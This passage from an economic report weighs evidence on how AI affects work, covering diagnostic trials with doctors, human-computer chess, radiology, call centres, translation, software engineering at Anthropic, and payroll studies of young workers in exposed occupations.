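McDuff and colleagues (2023) found a larger benefit in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*. They gave 20 doctors 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses. Doctors who used a Google model listed the correct diagnosis more often than doctors who used search engines, but less often than the model alone.

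A later trial by Goh and colleagues (2025) tested 92 doctors on treating and managing patients rather than diagnosing them. GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by 6.5 percentage points, to about the level of GPT-4 alone, a narrower gap than in the earlier trial. Doctors using the model also spent about two minutes longer on each case. This result is unusual because the tool improved quality but increased the human work per case.

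Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science*, reports a much wider gap between AI and doctors. The company's system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and debates the diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

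| Trial and measure | Doctors without the AI | AI alone | Doctors with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), median diagnostic score | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| McDuff and colleagues, right diagnosis among the top ten | 44% | 59% | 52% |
| Microsoft AI, very hard cases | 36% | 83% | not reported |
| Microsoft AI, emergency cases | 47% | 80% | not reported |

The doctors in Microsoft's comparison were generalists working alone. TechCrunch pointed out that specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases, and the study did not test them. The reference materials available to the doctors also affect the size of the gap between their scores and the system's. Space Daily's *Microsoft's experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the system scored up to 85.5%, against 20% for 21 physicians. In the newer study, access to textbooks and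 search raised the physicians' accuracy by more than half.

The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not establish what would happen to patients. A real patient may leave out a symptom or describe it badly, so somebody has to draw it out, and somebody has to notice that the person looks ill. When a machine is given a written case, people have already done these tasks, among others.

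The reported results compare AI alone with doctors who did not have it, so even if the 83% held up in a hospital, it would not show whether a doctor adds anything to the system. Begeek's *DxO : l'IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a study at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston comparing the system's recommendations with doctors'. That would test the system under more realistic conditions, but to find out what the doctor adds, the hospital would also need to measure how doctors perform with the system's advice.

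### Chess

Chess has the longest record of people and computers playing together. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov (2010) explains in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the machines removed his advantage in calculating tactics.

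"Freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won the best-known one, held online in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov reports that teams of people and computers beat even the strongest computers, including Hydra, a machine built for chess. He credits the amateurs' win to their skill at directing the computers, and concludes that a weak player with a good method can beat a strong player with a worse one.

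Supporters of human-machine teams often cite these results, but the advantage has been hard to demonstrate since. In a 2014 freestyle event, teams won 53 games and computers alone won 42, according to the writer Kevin Kelly in *Wired*. The lead is modest, and the totals are not adjusted for the number of entrants of each kind or the quality of their hardware. Chess programs have improved since then and are now so much stronger than any grandmaster that a person who overrules one in a normal game will usually choose a worse move.

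If people still add anything to the play of chess programs, it should show in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the main international federation allows computer help. Players can choose which positions to analyse for hours, compare several programs and steer the game towards positions that programs judge badly. Nearly all games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws, which suggests that no finalist contributes much more than the others.

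The draws suggest that whatever people contribute now rarely changes the result, but they do not prove that people add nothing. Chess is probably a draw when both sides play well enough, so a slightly better team may be unable to turn its advantage into a win. The championships also have no computer-only entrants, so they lack the comparison that made freestyle chess informative.

Chess also shows that teams of people and machines can keep an advantage after machines overtake individuals. The amateurs won eight years after Deep Blue's victory, and the teams' lead may have lasted well beyond that. But chess programs of that period played only chess and improved fairly steadily, so the interval could be different for office work.

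### From hours per task to jobs

All these trials measure some form of labour per unit or quality while holding demand fixed, so they cannot show how buyers would respond. Noy and Zhang's experiment, for example, did not test how many press releases a company would order if each took 40% less time. Given that saving, orders would have to rise by 67% to keep total writing hours level. For the programmers who saved 56% of their time, usage would have to grow to nearly 2.3 times its earlier level.

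In the field trials of Copilot, developers did real work for their employers. If the 26% rise in pull requests reflects a true rise in output, each unit took about 21% less labour, and the companies used everything their staff produced. But the companies had already hired those developers, and the trials did not track whether they later budgeted for more software or fewer programmers.

A trial of one task also leaves out its effects on other work. If a developer finishes more code, a colleague has to spend more time reviewing it, and a record of the developer's hours won't include that time. A better diagnosis may lead to more treatment, or it may save a patient several useless appointments. These effects could change total human work by more than the minutes saved on the original task.

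The results also go out of date quickly. METR measured a 19% slowdown in its original group of developers and, less than a year later, estimated an 18% time saving for the ten who returned, although selection makes the two figures hard to compare. The experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis end in mid-2023, before most people had used an AI agent. An old trial can still show how people misuse advice or misjudge their own speed, but its estimate of the time saved applies only to the tools it tested.

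New trials may not be able to replace the old ones, because the people who benefit most from AI are the least willing to work without it, even for pay, and their hours matter most for the estimate. Comparing two models on a fixed task avoids this problem but can measure only how much each new model saves relative to the last.

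## Tools in daily use: radiology, call centres, translation and software

Once a tool is in everyday use, hospitals can respond by ordering more scans, shops by translating more of their listings, and employers by hiring fewer beginners. Radiology, call centres, translation and software have used AI for several years, long enough to show changes in labour per unit of output, usage, and the number or pay of workers.

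### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious, Quartz reports, that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than in 2016. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts their average income in 2025 at $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 36% over those years, so the real gain was close to 10%.

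The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the talk, thinks that Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over the diagnostic task, but that his advice to stop training radiologists depended on many things outside that expertise. Hinton has since said that he was referring only to image analysis.

Hospitals have many AI tools to choose from. IntuitionLabs, a software firm, counts 1,614 entries on the September 2026 list of AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). At the end of 2025, 1,104 of the 1,451 entries were for radiology. But most radiology models detect a single finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. About 60% of them cover stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from another hospital. Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate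 that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all.

#### The part of the job that is reading

A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the total included meals, as well as teaching and surgical procedures that many radiologists never do, so the typical radiologist who reads images probably spends more than half of the working day on them.

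If software did all the reading, imaging would have to grow to keep radiologists as busy as before. It would have to grow by 56% if reading had taken 36% of their hours, and by 150% if reading had taken 60%.

#### Rules that require a person

The FDA requires more of software that works alone than of software that assists a doctor. Makers of assistive tools need only show that their product matches others on the market, and a licensed physician still reads the scan and signs the report. Makers of autonomous tools must also prove that the software will refuse any image it can't handle. IDx-DR, one of the few autonomous tools to pass, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It accepts only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage, and it stops if the picture is blurred.

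Malpractice insurers add a second barrier. Many policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer, Berkley, has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that let software sign reports would carry the risk itself. While these rules last, each scan needs some of a radiologist's time, however good the software becomes.

Experience with mammography gives some reason for caution about detection software. From 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 extra for a screening mammogram if they used such software, and by 2010 they used it on about 74% of mammograms. In a study of 43 clinics, adopting the software added human work, with 20% more biopsies, but those clinics found no more cancer.

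#### Why imaging grew

Faster reading of scans has coincided with a boom in imaging before. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital files. Within a year of the switch, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Works in Progress reports no layoffs of radiologists. Quicker results probably caused some of this growth, since doctors began to order whole-body scans they had once reserved for exceptional injuries, but scanners also became faster in those years.

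Imaging has grown much more slowly since the earlier boom. The American College of Radiology's ACR Bulletin reports that imaging per Medicare patient rose by 13% between 2005 and 2021. That is less than 1% a year, compared with about 6% a year during the boom, though the two figures cover different patients.

Payment rules also affect how many scans doctors order. In *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055*, patients in traditional Medicare, which pays for each service, averaged 0.70 CT scans, compared with 0.40 in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers receive a fixed sum per person. Some of that gap may reflect differences in health. Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology* reports that volumes are also rising because doctors order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits and because nurses and other non-physicians are ordering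 more of them.

Medicare also sets the fee for a reading, so a practice that reads scans more cheaply keeps the saving, at least until Medicare revises the fee. Because hardly any of the saving reaches the price, cheaper reading can raise usage mainly by shortening waits.

In the same projection, imaging grows by 17% to 27% by 2055, depending on the type of scan. Population growth accounts for 73% to 88% of the increase and ageing for the rest. However, the projection holds use per person constant within each group, so it excludes any effect of cheaper reading on use. If recent trends in use per person continue until 2030, the range widens to between a 6% fall and a 45% rise.

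This evidence doesn't show exactly how much each factor contributed to past growth, but it suggests that AI contributed little. Too few radiologists used the tools, on too few kinds of scan, to make reading scans much cheaper. Because AI has barely reduced the labour needed per scan so far, radiology offers little evidence on whether demand preserves jobs when such reductions occur.

The supply of radiologists also makes the employment figures harder to interpret. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that the number of practising radiologists rose by only 12% between 2010 and 2022, although training posts rose by 33%. Because radiologists are so scarce, a fall in demand would lower pay and vacancies long before it reduced headcount. Pay is currently high, and vacancies are at a record level.

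### Call centres

Call centres give a better measure of labour per unit because they record how long each conversation takes. *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, covers 5,179 support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. An AI tool suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company gave agents the tool at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet have it.

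"Generative AI at Work", a study of customer-support agents, found that those with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues an hour, according to its 2023 version (15% in the version published in 2025). New and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced improved very little. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. The paper suggests that the model had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed on their methods. If so, the tool made beginners more useful by spreading skills that had been scarce.

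A 14% gain in productivity cuts labour per issue by about 12%, so the company would need 14% more issues to keep its agents equally busy. Cheaper support is unlikely to bring in many more issues, because people contact a help desk when something has gone wrong and rarely pay per question. Shorter waits might encourage a few more people to ask.

Newer systems answer the customer directly. The March 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, describes automated help with payments and billing as common among business customers (Anthropic, 2026). *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) uses Anthropic's data and finds that customer service representatives are the second most exposed of 756 occupations, after computer programmers.

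The effect on headcount varies from firm to firm. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, with AI handling around half of customer conversations. A cut of that size is close to what one would expect if the number of conversations barely grew. However, the company moved some of the staff to other jobs, and it has a reason to advertise the cut because it sells this kind of software.

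The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its assistant did the work of 700 agents, then began recruiting people again in 2025 because service had suffered. Commonwealth Bank of Australia also dropped a plan to replace 45 staff with a voice bot in 2025. In a survey by the research firm Gartner in October 2025, only about a fifth of customer service managers said they had cut staff because of AI. Just over half said staffing had stayed steady while they had more customers to serve.

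Call-centre jobs could still be lost later even where headcount is steady now. Staff leave often, so an employer can shrink the team by not replacing them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 5% fewer customer service representatives in 2034 than in 2024, a modest fall for an occupation that ranks second in exposure.

### Translation

Machine translation has been free and widely available since the 2000s, so translators have had a capable specialised tool for longer than most office workers. Many now edit a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. In a 2024 experiment, the economist Ali Merali varied which language model 300 professional translators used. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut the time per task by 12.3% and raised earnings per minute by 16.1%.

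Earnings rose because the experiment paid a set amount per task, plus a bonus for quality. In the open market, clients know the machine did part of the job and can demand a lower rate. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares could be lower.

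Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes studied employment across 695 local labour markets in the United States. Translator employment grew more slowly where people took up Google Translate faster, by about 0.7 percentage points for each additional percentage point of use. They estimate that the country would have gained 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation.

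Yet the occupation grew over the same period, from roughly 58,000 interpreters and translators in 2010 to 78,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It would be a mistake to conclude from these totals alone that machine translation did no harm, as writers once did with bank tellers. The count also combines translators with interpreters, who work with live speech in places such as courts and hospitals and have faced less competition from machines.

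The volume of translation grew enormously when the price fell to zero. Google said in 2016 that its service translated more than 100 billion words a day. At 2,500 words a day each, that would take 40 million human translators. Machines did nearly all of the additional translation, because a person who wants to read a foreign menu or message doesn't need a translator to check the result.

Much of this use was never paid work. In the June 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) classes 44% of the conversations that produce a translation as personal and 42% as work. Cheap translation can also create jobs outside translation. Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found that better machine translation on eBay raised exports through the site by 10.9%, which means more work for sellers, packers and couriers.

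### Software

Anthropic reports that the share of projects with AI coding agent activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of its own agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of an unusual employer by its own staff, provides the most detailed figures since the coding trials. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), commits (saved changes to the code) per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. If commits had stayed the same size, each would take about 80% less of an engineer's time. The study also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that added code rose sharply after adoption. Engineers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often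 than code written by people. But engineers did not adopt the agents at random, so those with the most to gain may have started first.

The remaining human task is to direct and check the agents. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. The share of work time that staff spend managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Waiting for a person causes 80% of the delays in Claude sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The O-ring and weak-link models predict this bottleneck.

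Between early 2025 and autumn 2026, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of all its technical staff. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that the company tripled in size over this period. If its technical staff also tripled, from 100 to 300 for example, the number of juniors would still have doubled, from 21 to 42.

Few employers grow like that, and at a company whose workforce stays the same size, the same change in shares would mean a third fewer junior jobs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a *Guardian* article in which outside researchers question the motives behind the study, and its framing. Anthropic was expected to go public at the time, and it benefits if investors believe its product replaces labour.

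People at 58 companies that use Claude similarly reported few layoffs but reduced hiring in interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026). Live in the Future's *Claude Writes 80% of Anthropic's Code* cites official national figures of 2.37 million people in software development and computer design in May 2026, about 4% below the peak of 2.48 million. If every employer had cut labour per unit of software by 80% and built no more software, four fifths of those jobs would have gone. Most companies must therefore be saving far less time than Anthropic, building far more software, or both.

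Even the 4% may have other causes. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic, interest rates rose sharply from 2022, and a change in US tax law that year made companies deduct the cost of software development over several years. All three would have reduced hiring even without AI.

Prices would help to tell these explanations apart, but companies write much of their software for their own use and sell much of the rest by subscription. When features become cheaper to build, subscribers may get more of them for the same monthly fee. Without a price per unit, nobody can calculate how strongly buyers respond to cheaper software.

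### How people divide the work with AI

The Anthropic Economic Index offers the most detailed public record of who does what when people use AI. For each edition, Claude reads a large sample of anonymised conversations and assigns each to one of five types:

| Type | What the user does | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with little further exchange | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
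| Task iteration | Works through the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Augmentation |

In August 2025, the split between automation and augmentation depended heavily on the product. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found that 77% of transcripts from the API, which companies use to send requests to Claude from their own software, showed automation and 12% showed augmentation. In the chat product, the two were nearly even.

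The share of chat conversations classed as augmentation has risen and fallen since Anthropic began the series. It was 56% in January 2025, 47% that August and 52% in November, according to the January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026). PPC Land gives 53% for February 2026. These figures show no steady shift towards automation, but they leave out users who moved their work elsewhere, particularly programmers, who have been switching from chat to Claude Code.

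That shift also affects the API figures. The March 2026 edition reports that automation in the API "decreased sharply". By then Claude Code produced a large share of API traffic, and it splits a programming task into many small requests that the classifier labels separately. PPC Land attributes the drop to this change in classification. The 77% figure therefore applies to August 2025, and the later fall doesn't establish that businesses moved work from the machine back to people.

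The newest edition, from June 2026, measures more closely how many decisions users leave to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks. About two thirds of the difference arises because users delegate more within the same kinds of task. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork and a single instruction in Claude Code, so the label for the same kind of work depends partly on which product the user works in.

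The measured split between automation and augmentation also depends on how researchers define the two. Jadhav and Danve, using Anthropic's data, report that 78.7% of interactions are augmentation, but they include feedback loops, which make up 32.5%. Anthropic's definition counts feedback loops as automation, which would reduce the augmentation share to 46.2%. The choice of classifier has a smaller effect. When Appel and colleagues used an older version of Claude to classify the August 2025 chats, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%.

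The labels "automation" and "augmentation" describe an exchange between a user and a model, but the worker affected may not be part of that exchange. With the call-centre tool in *Generative AI at Work*, software sends the customer's message to a model and receives a suggested reply, with no further discussion. The classifier would probably label this automation, even though a human agent reads the suggestion and decides what to send. Conversely, a manager might spend an hour with Claude refining a report that a junior analyst used to write. That conversation would count as augmentation, although the analyst would have lost the work.

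Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their sessions. Those who delegated most to the AI were the most optimistic about their own pay and job prospects. About 10% of all respondents thought they were likely to lose their jobs within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of job loss above 60%. The survey records only expectations, and the respondents are regular users of one product, many of them programmers and managers. Still, their answers match the pattern in hiring, in which AI benefits the people who direct it but not the beginners who might have done the task.

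### Why some occupations grew and others shrank

The table compares the four occupations on the same measures.

| | Labour per unit | Usage | Jobs and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | Little change from AI so far | Imaging per Medicare patient up 13%, 2005–2021 | About 10% more radiologists in a decade; pay up 48% before inflation |
| Call centres | Down 12% with an assistant; close to zero when AI answers alone | Probably little response to lower cost | Large cuts at a few firms, steady staffing at many |
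| Translation | Lower for edited drafts; zero for most words | Enormous growth, nearly all by machine | More jobs than in 2010, but an estimated 28,000 fewer than without the machine |
| Software | Down by perhaps 80% per commit at Anthropic, less elsewhere | Much more code; no reliable price | US jobs about 4% below their peak; fewer junior hires |

Workers fared better where each additional unit of work still needed a person, even if usage grew less. Translation had by far the largest growth in volume, but translators did worse than radiologists, whose volume grew slowly. A radiologist has to sign for every extra scan, while Google Translate can process a billion extra words without a translator. Content moderation is closer to translation. Works in Progress reports that machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

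But radiology differs from the other three in several ways. The law requires a human reader, the tools cover only part of the work, patients are getting older, and training places limit the number of competitors. Any one of these might have been enough to protect radiologists' jobs, and four occupations are too few to tell which mattered most. If the legal requirement is the main protection, a rule change could end it quickly, but if the main protection is that the tools are not good enough, better models could end it without a change in the law. An ageing population would keep demand for radiologists growing in either case, though only while each scan still takes some human time.

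Comparisons within one occupation would be more informative. In 2022 European regulators approved ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit that can report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Researchers could compare hospitals that adopt it with similar hospitals that do not. If the adopters employ as many radiologists as the others a few years later, the requirement for a radiologist's signature was not what preserved those jobs.

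## Payroll records and national statistics

Four occupations are too few to show how AI affects work in general, so economists also compare hundreds of occupations, using payroll records, government surveys and data on company spending. These sources count jobs, which the experiments could not do, but they rarely record which tools people use. Most studies therefore begin by estimating which jobs AI could affect.

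### Scoring jobs for exposure

The most common score comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who used O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and rated whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. According to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), a task gets full weight if the model can do it directly and half weight if the model also needs extra software. If a job has ten equally important tasks, and a model could do three directly and four more with extra software, the job's score is (3 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.5. Researchers then rank occupations by score, often split them into five groups (quintiles), and compare how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

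Different scores rank occupations somewhat differently. Across 889 occupations, this score has a correlation of 0.85 with an older index by Felten and colleagues. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* compares seven measures and finds marked differences. One based on patents points to engineering and applied science, while Anthropic's usage data point to social jobs such as teaching and coaching. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do but low on how much workers use it.

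A high score means AI could save time on much of the job. Whether it replaces the worker or helps them depends on the remaining tasks and demand for the output.

### Earlier forecasts against outcomes

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, checks two sets of occupation scores against changes in jobs and pay from 2019 to 2024. The older set comes from Frey and Osborne, who put about 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. The newer set uses 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot to measure how well AI handles the activities in each job. The check covers 70 occupations, all from the top or bottom of the Copilot ranking.

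| Frey and Osborne's risk | Occupations | Average change in jobs | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +22% |

Frey and Osborne were right that low-risk jobs would do better. But the averages count every occupation equally, however small. The high-risk group includes people who work as models, whose numbers rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk group would show an average decline of about 6%, the same as the moderate group. Consumer prices rose by roughly 23% over the period, so real pay changed little in any group.

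Employment grew by 4% in the occupations with the highest Copilot scores and fell by 1% in those with the lowest. Employment also changed very differently in occupations with similar scores. It fell by 51% among telemarketers, who scored 0.40, and grew by 14% among sales representatives for services, who scored 0.46. However, the pandemic disrupted much of this period, and ChatGPT had been available to employers for only about two years by the end of it.

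### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to separate workers by age. Its main sample follows the same American firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month.

They find no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. If young workers' employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace with the other three quintiles, there would have been 110 of them for every 100 at the start. There were 89, a shortfall of 19%. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

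The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their positions more often than others, and base pay hardly diverged.

The study also uses Anthropic's labels for automation and augmentation. Where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among the youngest workers was about 10 percentage points lower. Augmenting use had no significant effect on that group, but was associated with growth about 2 percentage points higher among workers aged 41 to 49. This is some of the best evidence that the way people use AI matters for jobs, although the labels are only a rough guide to whether AI replaced anyone's work.

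Two checks weaken the headline result. The first controls for the share of graduates in each occupation, which reduces the employment gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI from 18 percentage points to 9. Graduates' jobs could have declined for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI could also mainly replace knowledge that universities teach, in which case the 18-point figure is the better estimate.

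The other check compares ADP's firms with a national survey by the Census Bureau. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 13 points at ADP's firms but 2 in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The results match closely in professional, information and financial services and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are also larger than average, and some young people may have found work at newer firms outside the sample. These differences are reasons not to apply the 19% to the whole economy.

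### The dispute over timing

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the decline began too early for AI to be the main cause. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. In a database of 238 million American job advertisements, vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates that March. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, also date the decline to before ChatGPT.

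Iscenko and Curto Millet add that almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. For a chatbot to have caused this, companies would have had to reorganise around an unreliable product within six months, before its business version was on sale.

They also show why a general hiring freeze would appear to hit the young hardest. Suppose a profession has equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

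This explains why the number of young workers fell but not why employers stopped hiring, since a hiring freeze caused by AI would produce the same pattern. Advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which is stronger evidence against AI as the cause. If AI had mainly replaced beginners, advertisements for junior posts should have fallen faster.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that jobs exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Allowing for this sensitivity leaves the gap for young workers almost unchanged. Both sides cite research on interest rates by Zens and colleagues, whose estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may understate how much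 the 2022 rate increases hurt software and finance.

The reply also concedes part of the argument about timing. When the analysis accounts for changes that affect a whole firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, so other factors probably explain at least some of the earlier decline.

The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* also covers the pandemic boom in exposed occupations, when young workers' employment in them rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It then fell by about 30 points, which reversed the boom and left it about 17 points below its relative level before the pandemic. The boom was over by late 2022, but the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was still widening after interest rates had stabilised and started to fall.

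Interest rates alone are therefore a good explanation for much of 2022 and 2023, but a poor one for the years since 2024. AI fits the later period better, but remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners, might too.

### Firms that use AI

Comparing employers that adopted AI with those that did not tests its effects more directly than comparing occupations. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. The economists linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived.

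By December 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots daily. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young staff any more than others did.

The content of the work did change. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with an active AI policy had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks in their job. Hours may have held steady partly because employers found other uses for the time chatbots saved on some tasks. But even where employers provided chatbots and training and encouraged their use, only 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. The records end before AI agents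 came into wide use.

French data show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

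The Danish and French results count against the idea that AI adopters are directly replacing their young staff. They are weaker evidence on indirect effects. For example, a firm might stop hiring beginners because it expects to use AI soon, or because it has lost business to a competitor that already uses it.

Evidence of replacement is clearer for freelancers. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) studied payments that thousands of firms made through Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of the firms' spending that went to online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had used these marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

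Stevens compared firms by how heavily they had relied on freelancers before ChatGPT. The heaviest users of freelancers spent only 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending, while the next group spent 30 cents more. If AI did the same work, it did so at a small fraction of the price, and more orders for that work would bring little back to the freelancers.

However, the ratio leaves out staff time spent running the AI, and some firms may have dropped the work or given it to employees. Freelance spending among the heaviest users was also unusually high in late 2021, so part of the fall may be a return to normal. Freelancers' share of total spending fell by about half a percentage point while AI's share rose by nearly three points, so most of the new AI spending cannot have come from freelance budgets.

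### What employment totals can hide

The newest American figures show no general decline in employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, use the government's monthly household survey up to August 2026 to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They look only at summers because graduate unemployment always rises then. They find no significant increase in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had not recently looked for one.

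This can be consistent with the ADP result. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a shop instead counts as employed, but still adds to the shortfall in exposed jobs. The survey also covers relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest effect.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) examines payrolls in 72 industries up to the first quarter of 2026 and finds no decline linked to exposure to AI. Workplaces that existed before ChatGPT had a net job loss equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment. But they had lost jobs at least as fast between 2019 and 2022, and new workplaces more than made up the loss. Someone who tracked only the older workplaces could mistake normal turnover for an effect of AI.

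The same paper notes that payroll data would look the same whether AI had no effect or its effect was still spreading slowly. Brookings adds that fewer than a fifth of American firms use AI at all, so current results describe early adopters. Employment is also a net figure, so jobs that AI removes and jobs that cheaper output adds can cancel out. Payrolls also exclude the freelancers in Stevens's data, who are not employees.

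These statistics also cannot separate the effects of specialised tools from those of general-purpose models. A payroll record gives a person's job title and pay but not the software they used. If a hospital hires fewer clerks, the cause might be a billing program that does one task, a language model that does many, or a smaller budget. Exposure scores built around language models do not solve this, because office jobs that suit a language model often suit older software too. The studies therefore provide little evidence on whether a job that survived one narrow tool will survive a model that can also take over its remaining tasks.

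### The labour share

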